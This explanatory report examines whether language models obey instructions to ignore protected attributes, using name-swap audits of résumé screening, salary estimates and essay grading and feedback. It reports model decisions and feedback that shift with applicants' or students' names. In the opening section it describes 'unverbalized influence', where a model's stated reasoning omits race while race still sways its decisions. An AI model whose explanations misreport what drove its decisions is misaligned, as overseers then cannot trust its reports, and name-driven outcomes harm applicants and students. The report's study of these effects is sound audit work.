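# Do Language Models Follow Instructions to Ignore a Protected Attribute?

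## What it means for a model to ignore a protected attribute

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in a passage and produces a continuation. Employers and schools use such models to make or prepare judgments about people. A recruiter can give a model a job posting and a résumé and ask whether the applicant should get a phone interview, and a teacher can give it an essay and a marking scheme and ask for a score. The request goes into a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The screening prompt in Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) told the model to act as a hiring manager, look at one posting and one candidate profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. More than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over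 AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), though that figure includes software other than language models.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that by law or policy should not affect a decision. Résumés and essays carry information about these attributes, and removing it is hard. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, point out that a model can infer identity from a location, word choice or a college. Details from which an attribute can be inferred are called proxies. Amazon disclosed in 2018 that an experimental recruiting tool had marked down graduates of all-women's colleges. Recruiters often can't remove proxies without also removing achievements they need to read.

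A deployer, the organization that uses the model, may leave the applicant's file unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate or to disregard the applicant's race and gender. Any such sentence is an ignore instruction. It costs almost nothing, requires no retraining, and gives the deployer something to show an auditor. It is less clear what a model would have to do to obey it.

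The usual way to check comes from labor economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, half under White-sounding names and half under African-American-sounding ones. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of the others, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, they could attribute the gap to the names. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies, which contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. An employer would notice the same résumé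 arriving twice under two names, so these experiments compared averages over different résumés. A model that starts each request afresh has no memory of earlier ones, so a name-substitution audit can submit the identical file under names that signal different groups. Gao and colleagues ran such an audit on fourteen models and found a significant gap in favor of White names only in the oldest.

### Equal totals, equal treatment and blindness

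The figures above are all group gaps, meaning differences in average outcome between two groups on comparable material. In a model audit, the material can be identical. A group gap of zero, which a deployer might take to mean that a model ignores race, is a weak requirement. Suppose a model screens 100 applications, each once under a White-coded name and once under a Black-coded name, with nothing else changed.

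| | Passes under the Black-coded name | Fails under the Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes under the White-coded name** | 40 | 6 |
| **Fails under the White-coded name** | 6 | 48 |

Under each set of names, 46 applications pass, so the gap is zero. But 12 applications got a different answer when only the name changed, and each of these is a discordant pair. Let *b* be the number of pairs that pass only under the White-coded name, *c* the number that pass only under the Black-coded name, and *n* the total number of pairs. The group gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, here (6 − 6)/100. The share of applications whose outcome depends on the name is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, here 12 percent. This share counts errors in both directions, whereas they cancel in the group gap, so the gap can be zero even when some applicants pass or fail because of a name.

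Human employers show a similar pattern. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference between male and female applicants, but the gender gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, with firms split roughly evenly between favoring men and favoring women. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared outcomes within each ad and found that 8.4 percent of employers favored the White names while 3.5 percent favored the Black names. Each ad received up to four different résumés, so some of this split must come from the résumés themselves, and the percentages are not quite rates of discordant pairs. They still show that an average gap can be the net result of decisions going both ways.

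A stronger standard is therefore that no individual decision depends on the attribute, which means no discordant pairs at all. (This presumes that the model gives the same answer when it gets the same input twice. Gao and colleagues arranged that by setting the temperature, the control for randomness in a model's output, to zero. Otherwise some pairs will disagree by luck.)

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, take ignoring a fact to mean deciding as one would have decided without knowing it. With a model, a tester can find that decision by removing the race and gender information from the file, submitting it again, and recording the answer, which is called the blinded baseline.

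A model that matches its blinded baseline under both names must give both versions of each application the same answer, so its group gap is zero. But a zero gap doesn't prove that a model matches its baseline. Suppose the model in the example passes 46 of the 100 applications when it sees no names. The deployer restores the names and adds an ignore instruction, and the model now passes every application. There is no group gap and there are no discordant pairs, but 54 applications that would have failed blind now pass under both names, so the model is not deciding as if it had never seen them. The case is extreme, but Christian and Mazor did find that instructions to ignore race and gender moved two models' answers further from the blinded baseline.

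A screener that is equally lenient with applicants of all races may give them little reason to complain of racial discrimination. But an employer who wanted the old screening standard without the influence of race has ended up with a different standard, and a school in the same position would have inflated its grades. The blinded baseline is a benchmark for ignoring an attribute but a poor one for fairness, because a model that never sees a name can still react to the college or the neighborhood.

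After an ignore instruction, a model might still be influenced by race but stop mentioning it in its stated reasoning, the explanation or chain of thought that models often write alongside a decision. In the example, the same 12 applications would still pass or fail depending on the name, while all 200 explanations were about experience and skills. An effect on decisions that the stated reasoning does not mention is called an unverbalized influence. A manager who read only the explanations could not tell this model from one that had disregarded the name.

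### People find it hard too

To follow an ignore instruction, a model must do something that humans do imperfectly. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it. Christian and Mazor note that this difficulty persists when experimenters tell participants to overcome it or offer them an incentive for pretending not to know.

*Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) tested the skill on 1,001 adults with two guessing games. About half played Battleship, where players find hidden ships on a grid, and the rest played Hangman, where they guess a hidden word letter by letter. Each person played five normal games and five with the solution visible throughout. In the games with a visible solution, the experimenters promised a bonus for playing as though it weren't there.

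The pretenders imitated ignorance fairly well. In Battleship they took 15.8 guesses on average, against 16.1 in normal games. In Hangman they overdid it slightly, with 2.8 wrong letters against 1.9, but they made more mistakes on the words that real players found hard. They also slowed down at roughly the right moments. Other participants who watched replays and tried to spot the pretending were right 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

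Statistical analysis revealed differences that the human judges had missed. Pretend games resembled one another more than real games did, and in Battleship, players who were pretending exaggerated their pauses. A simple classifier using three summary measures identified pretend games with 72 percent accuracy in Battleship and 60 percent in Hangman.

The most telling test used a half-finished Hangman game in which the category was fruit and the board showed _A_A_A. Of the players who didn't know the answer, 90 percent guessed B or N next, as someone thinking of BANANA would. Among players who were pretending not to know the answer, 78 percent did so when the word was BANANA, but only 29 percent did when it was PAPAYA. Both groups of pretenders saw the same board and were trying to imitate the same ignorant player, so their guesses should have matched. Much like a name swap, the test changes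 only the fact that people are supposed to disregard and checks whether their answers change. The answers changed a great deal, even though the pretenders' play looked genuine to observers and came close to genuine play on several averages.

Mazor and colleagues think that people who pretend not to know something run a simplified model of their own mind and act out what it predicts, rather than suppressing what they know. If recruiters do the same with a name on a résumé, they are correcting for whatever bias they believe they have, and they will correct too much or too little when that belief is wrong. The researchers studied parlor games, which are very different from hiring, and their account doesn't predict what a language model will do. But it does give a reason to doubt that good intentions are enough to disregard a fact.

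Institutions sometimes get around the problem by withholding the information, as orchestras do when they audition players behind a screen. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* reviews such methods for algorithms as well as for people. Language models have an advantage over a recruiter who has already seen the protected attribute, because a fresh copy of the model can judge the same file with the attribute removed and have no memory of it.

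### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in law

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that doesn't refer to the attribute but puts one group at a disadvantage. Kline and colleagues illustrate the difference with two 2019 lawsuits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. In one, staff at two branches of a retail chain allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, a trucking company gave applicants a physical abilities test that allegedly screened out women disproportionately.

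Discordant pairs are evidence about disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues write that an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact someone depends on perceived race, whatever the motive. They say it is unclear whether audit statistics alone could win a case in court. A firm that passed an audit would probably need further evidence too, they add, because bias can enter at later stages of hiring or affect applicants whose qualifications differ from those in the test.

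Disparate impact is a separate problem, and an ignore instruction may not reduce it. An audit holds qualifications fixed, but they vary in real applicant pools. A model could match its blinded baseline on every file and still reject one group more often because, for example, it penalizes employment gaps and that group has more of them.

Federal enforcement of this second theory has weakened, but private lawsuits have continued. Under the EEOC's 2022 guidance, employers that used AI remained responsible for unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. Wilson and Caliskan report that the guidance disappeared in January 2025, though the anti-discrimination laws did not change. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as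 Age Claim Class Action*.

The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023 in federal court in Northern California. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the federal claims Derek Mobley proceeded on, over race, disability and age, all allege disparate impact. Workday denies the claims and told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers a charge of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, and it doesn't rule out the use of proxies for those traits. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that such tools can detect signs of illness, like medical leave, and screen people out on that basis.

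Lin also ruled in March 2026 that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* case page. In the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, Workday opposed certification of the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of those people there is no evidence its AI features ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear both motions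 on March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

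## Measuring how names change résumé screening before any instruction is given

An instruction to ignore names can only remove an influence that exists, so testers first measure how much names affect screening under the ordinary prompt, without that instruction. Gao and colleagues did this with fourteen models in June 2026. Their design closely follows the field experiments, and they report the raw counts for every model, so readers can redo the calculations.

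### From job posting to discordant pair

The researchers began with 6,007 entry-level US job postings from Revelio Labs, a labor-market data company, chosen to match the mix of large employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each posting, they invented four applicants, each with a school, degree, grade average and work history assembled from databases of schools and employers in the right area and industry. After removing incomplete records, they had 6,006 postings and 24,024 applicants.

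They then made two copies of each applicant, one with a distinctively White first and last name and one with a distinctively Black name. Age, gender, education and experience stayed the same. For the gender test, they made male and female versions with both sets of names, which gave 48,048 male-female pairs.

Names are an imprecise signal of race because they can also suggest income or nationality, and a model may react to how often a name appears in its training text. Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found that changing how names were matched on frequency could determine whether Black or White names were favored in most of their tests. Testers can at least check whether a model infers the intended race and gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*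 (2024), asked their models to state each fictitious applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90 percent of the time.

The prompt has to stay the same throughout. Gao and colleagues used a yes-or-no prompt that described each job only by its employer, title, location and posting date, and they turned off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering. This keeps the data clean, but a real employer might supply a full job description and leave the reasoning on. The results therefore describe quick judgments based on little information.

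The last step is to compare the two answers for each applicant and count the pairs in which they differ, with a separate count for each direction of difference.

### Working the test on GPT-3.5-turbo

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the oldest model in the audit. It gave both copies the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs add equally to the White and Black callback rates, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, only the White-named copy got a callback 953 times and only the Black-named copy 443 times. The group gap is therefore

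(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

Could a split of 953 to 443 be luck? McNemar's test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss. If race had no effect, the White-named copy would win half the tosses on average, which is 698 out of 1,396. The standard deviation of that number is √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The actual count is 255 above the average, nearly 14 standard deviations away. The usual form of the test squares this distance and makes a small correction because counts are whole numbers. With *b* = 953 and *c* = 443:

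χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

If names had no effect, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a value of 185.6 leaves no serious doubt that names have an effect.

The four applicants for each posting share an employer and a job title, so their results are not fully independent. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues redrew whole postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

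McNemar's statistic does not measure how much the gap matters, and in a large enough audit, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. Here, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-named copies about a quarter more often than White-named ones. The gap looks smaller in the pass rates because the model passed 91 percent of all files.

### The direction changed after 2023

Nine of the thirteen newer models favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

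The gender gap changed in the same way. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve newer models with gender results, ten favored women and two showed no significant gap. The table shows eight of the fourteen models. A positive gap means the model favored White or male names, and the share of discordant pairs is calculated from the race counts.

| Model and release date | Callback rate | Only White name passes | Only Black name passes | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs | Gender gap (points) |
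|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
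| Gemma-4-31B, Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

The gap between White and Black names in the OpenAI models went from favoring White names, to favoring Black names, to neutral, as Gao and colleagues describe. But GPT-5.4-mini, the neutral model, changed its answer with the name in 7.4 percent of pairs, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-oss-120b is more extreme, with a gap close to zero but so few files passed that, among applicants with at least one successful copy, roughly six in ten had the other copy rejected.

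Some unknown part of the 11.7 percent reflects sensitivity to any change in the text, not to race. Two different White names might also produce discordant pairs, but Gao and colleagues did not run that comparison. The answers also vary slightly at random, even with the temperature set to zero. These effects matter less for the gap, because changes unrelated to race should cancel out over 24,024 pairs.

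Release date doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names, while its much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had a negligible one. The evidence for the gap's direction before the reversal comes from a single model.

### Older audits of GPT-3.5 point both ways

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight models read the résumé and an interview transcript, wrote a summary, and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 was typical, so it leaned the opposite way from the GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao and colleagues'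 audit. The overall pattern held when the researchers supplied only the résumé, and again when they replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These differences are tiny, but the scores bunched at multiples of five, so a small shift could move people across a cutoff. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would be hired. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. An audit that compared only Black with White applicants would have missed most of these differences,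 because it would have averaged Black women's higher scores with Black men's lower ones.

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some of the disagreement. The tasks also differed. A yes-or-no answer changes only when an applicant crosses the model's threshold, whereas a score can move anywhere on the scale. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no audit that doesn't detect the loss of a required skill may also miss a small effect of a name.

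### Choosing, ranking and writing emails

Other audits from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models they tested. They still show how much the result depends on the task.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome, without supplying a résumé or saying what the outcome was. They counted acceptances in more than two million emails. Hispanic men usually had the lowest acceptance rate. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, but the order of the groups changed with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, Llama2-7b accepted 54.6 percent of Black women and 49.6 percent of White men. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified",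 the model accepted 58.6 percent of Black women and 59.3 percent of White men. Because the models had to make up a decision without seeing a résumé, these figures probably reflect their associations with the names more than how they would weigh a name against a work history.

Wilson and Caliskan studied retrieval, a kind of search that ranks documents by relevance. They used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They ranked résumés by similarity to job descriptions and checked whose names were at the top. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of tests and female names in 11.1 percent. These figures are shares of tests, not effect sizes, so they can't be compared directly with a 2-point callback gap. An embedding model only measures the similarity of texts, including any names in them, and doesn't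 decide who deserves an interview.

A model that judges two equally good applicants separately can pass both, but if it has to pick one, even a slight preference can decide the outcome. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified résumés with different race and gender signals. Models that had to choose picked White men least often, though GPT-5 split its choices almost evenly. When the researchers let models decline to choose, GPT-5 did so for 98 percent of the equal software engineering pairs, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B did so for 37 percent. An employer that requires a choice therefore creates some of the decisions that a name can influence.

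Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for decisions such as promotions, university admissions and mortgage applications. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time, and 54.1 percent when only the names revealed gender. For layoffs, evictions and other bad outcomes, they chose nearly evenly, selecting men 51.3 percent of the time. Ethnicity made almost no difference. Rozado also describes an earlier experiment in which models favored women in direct comparisons but treated men and women more equally when rating the same kind of résumé one at a time.

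When a model compares candidates, the order in which they appear can also affect its choice. Most of the models Rozado tested leaned toward the first candidate in the prompt when the outcome was favorable. All four models tested by Roy and colleagues were better at picking the stronger résumé when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an audit always lists the White-named applicant first, an effect of order would look like an effect of race.

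### Salaries and written summaries

A model can favor a group in one output and disadvantage it in another. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to pick one name from a list of eight for each of 40 occupations. GPT-3.5 picked white women's names most often in 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. When asked to suggest salaries for people with identical biographies, the same models offered women up to 1.8 percent less than men in most of the occupations where the difference was significant.

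The most detailed evidence on pay comes from *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), an audit that made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models read all 29,808 versions in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. For each version, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

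The male versions received a higher average salary than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the female average. The male average remained higher in all 48 ways the researchers analyzed the data. Race differences were much less consistent, and the race labels were less reliable. In a check on 504 versions, four of the models identified the White versions as White only 8 percent of the time, and most of their other answers were that they couldn't tell.

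Names and descriptive words changed together, so the main result can't show which of them changed the salary estimate. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and crossed the two, putting male names on the "female" descriptions and vice versa. The male name, title and pronouns alone raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by $911 for Mistral, $1,171 for Llama and $1,208 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable effect. In the senior role, only Llama showed one. The male-coded words raised the estimate for all four models in both roles, so a good part of the gap in the main result is a response to wording. An instruction to ignore gender might leave that part in place, because a model could treat "decisive" as a qualification.

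This study and Gao and colleagues' audit both tested GPT-4o-mini. It favored women by 1.85 points for callbacks but men by $756 to $899 in salary. An employer that tested only its screening step would have missed the salary result. However, none of Keita and colleagues' five models is among the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-3.5 was retired before they could include it in the crossed experiment.

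The top five job suggestions for male and female versions of the same résumé overlapped only partly, but the differences may be noise rather than steering by gender. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists for men and women overlapped as much as two lists it produced from the identical prompt.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used that kind of comparison in a much larger study of summaries. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of fictitious résumés under names from eight race and gender groups. The first three sentences of each summary stated facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The assessments usually changed little too, but occasionally they changed a lot.

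The researchers then asked two models to score applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the full résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the one-sentence assessments, the group differences disappeared, but the share of applicants whose scores differed by at least two points across the eight names rose from 5.4 to 14.0 percent. Once again, there was no gap between groups despite many discordant pairs. To separate the effect of names from noise, the researchers also reran the model under the same name. Of the cases where a new name changed the assessment sharply, 72 to 88 percent also changed sharply on the rerun. Changing the name therefore mostly affected applications whose assessments already varied between identical runs. A tester can easily find many of these by running each file twice before changing anything.

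### What could have reversed the direction

It is unclear why newer models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo within a single audit. A separate question is why GPT-3.5 favors different groups in different audits.

Gao and colleagues used the same files and prompt for every model, so the cause of the first puzzle must lie in the models themselves. They suspect post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that has learned from raw text and train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They did not test this, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares models of the same architecture before and after post-training, and attributes the advantage for women and Black candidates to that stage. The models penalized disabled candidates, so post-training did not help every disadvantaged group.

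*Monocultural Biases* (2026) makes a similar comparison across several model families. Before post-training, the pooled estimate was close to zero for Black candidates (−0.003) and positive for women (0.020). Post-training raised these estimates by 0.015 and 0.011, respectively, and lowered the estimate for candidates over 40 by 0.036.

This is good evidence that post-training can push decisions toward Black and female applicants. But the models without post-training in *Monocultural Biases* already favored women and were close to neutral on race, which fits less well with the idea that models reproduce human employers' bias until developers correct it. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been post-trained, so something about the method must have changed after 2023, though neither comparison shows what.

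Post-training can't explain the second puzzle, in which results differ even though the model is roughly the same. Audit design is the obvious explanation, and the contrast between hiring and pay in the same models supports it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, go further, arguing that audit results reflect how the audit is built more than demographic bias. That is too strong as an explanation of the reversal, because Gao and colleagues kept the audit's construction fixed and the direction of the effect still changed.

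The surrounding context may matter as well. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women more, and penalized Black men less, when applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. They call this result suggestive because it covers only five states. By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the school district made no real difference. The strongest evidence that context matters is a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues summarize. After the researchers added realistic hiring details to the prompt, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. An employer that measures its baseline with a bare prompt may therefore no longer have the same baseline after adding a description of the company.

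## Measuring how student identity and writing style change grades and feedback

A model that grades essays usually returns a mark and some comments, and a student's identity could affect one without affecting the other. For example, two students might both get a B, but one gets advice about the argument while the other gets a list of spelling corrections. An audit that compared only the marks would miss this difference.

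The essay itself also complicates the test, because its grammar, vocabulary and examples can suggest a student's first language or social background, and teachers grade many of those same features. With a résumé, a tester can swap the name and keep the qualifications the same, even if some of them act as proxies. But when a model gives a low mark to an oddly phrased essay, swapping the name can't show whether the model marked down the phrasing or the kind of student it associates with that phrasing.

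Human graders are not a neutral standard. In an experiment that Education Next (2022) published, teachers were more likely to rate the same piece of writing as at or above grade level when it seemed to come from a white child than when it seemed to come from a Black child. The grades were essentially the same when teachers used a rubric, a marking scheme with specific criteria.

### Few studies change the name and record the mark

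Researchers have run far fewer name-swap experiments on grading than on hiring. The best recent data on current models come from *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), which used four of Popov's own unpublished texts rather than student essays. The experiment changed only the file name. Three versions were called "Document_from_Sergey", "Document_from_Chen" and "Document", and three more named an AI model as the source. Three models each marked the writing quality of every combination of text and file name 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 10,944 marks.

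The table shows how much higher or lower the Chen version scored than the Sergey version.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book passage | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess overview | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The name hardly changes marks on average, but its effect varies between texts. When the name was Chen, Gemini marked the book passage a third of a point lower and the exam answer a quarter of a point higher. Each figure is based on 152 marks, so chance is unlikely to explain differences that large. These opposite effects cancel out in the average, just as discordant pairs can cancel out to give a group gap of zero. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts and two more labels, between 36 and 82 percent of the variation due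 to labels depended on the particular text, depending on the model.

A quarter of a point out of 10 is a larger difference than it sounds, because all the models' marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Claude gave one of three marks in 76 percent of its replies, so a small change in its average means that some runs moved from one mark to the next. Popov also found that a file with a person's name tended to score higher than the file with no name. Removing names could therefore change a school's marks even if the model had treated every name alike.

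Popov's results are good evidence that marks are sensitive to names. They are weak evidence about which students gain or lose, because one Chen and one Sergey can't represent two ethnic groups, nor can four texts by one adult represent a classroom.

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference study from March 2026, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 to mark writing by 652 adolescents, who had answered questions about personal growth as part of a mental health trial. The models marked each text out of 100 four times: alone, with the student's demographic details, with a rubric, and with both. Adding the demographic details raised marks by 2.22 points on average, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both in the prompt, marks did not differ significantly from those for the text alone.

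The results suggest that the models still used the demographics when given the rubric, whereas the rubric seems to have made the human teachers disregard them. If the rubric alone lowers marks by 3 points, and the rubric plus demographics leaves them about where they started, the demographics were still raising them. The study can't show which groups the models favored, because the researchers never attributed the same text to students of different races. Marks rose significantly for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students and not for Black or Asian students, but the researchers tested each group separately, and an equally large rise can miss significance in a small group. Some of the demographic details, including religion and social class, were simulated.

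Older experiments did swap identities on the same text. Warr and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages with different descriptions of the student. Mentioning race raised the scores, with no significant difference between Black and White students. A significant difference appeared only when the description implied race without stating it, so tests that use only explicit labels can miss bias. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a third-grader's space story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as White and 0 when it described the student as Black. Hardy ran each prompt only once, in May 2024, so the two marks might have differed even with the same label.

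More evidence on names should come from Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), a registered trial in which 3,000 teachers mark real student work under randomly assigned names, with or without an AI assistant. Its planned end date was July 2026. None of these projects describes the comparison that matters most here, the same name swap with and without an instruction to ignore the protected attribute. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) leaves the effect of gender to future work. It also proposes testing prompts that tell a model to ignore its own earlier grading, but not prompts that tell it to ignore information about the student.

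### The same essay can get different advice

Researchers know more about feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a Stanford University study, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) to comment as an English teacher on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female."

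To find out what had changed, they compared each word's odds of appearing in comments for students labeled Black with its odds in comments on the same essays labeled White, and kept the words with a statistically significant difference. They then listed the 20 most distinctive words that were significant for more than one model. They did the same for the other labels.

Feedback to students labeled Black used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "evidence", "unclear" and "grammar" less often. Feedback to Hispanic students used "English", "vocabulary" and "family" more, and "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less. Girls' feedback contained "love" and "wonderful" more often than boys' did, and "specific" and "explain" less often. Tan and colleagues interpret the pattern for several groups as extra praise combined with withheld criticism, which a student might enjoy but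 learn less from.

The 20 words on the "Black" list made up 1.0 percent of the feedback when the prompt gave no label, 2.9 percent when it called the student Black, and 1.4 percent when it called the student White. These shares exclude very common words and words specific to the assignment. Both racial labels therefore increased the use of the listed words. The difference between the two labels is partly due to how the researchers chose the words, since they picked ones that differed in the same set of comments. Testing the list on new essays would have given a fairer estimate. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the topic. Only 24 to 38 percent of the top words were shared between the two assignments, although the researchers say many of the others were near-synonyms.

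The experiment measured feedback, not grades, so we don't know whether the models would have scored the essays differently. The prompt also asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs", then supplied the student's race. A model could reasonably take that as a request to use the information, which is the opposite of an instruction to ignore it.

Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a prompt, as The Hechinger Report points out, but school software often holds such records and could pass them to a model. More commonly, a model would pick up cues about race from a student's name. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names like Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that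 the study did not include the newest models.

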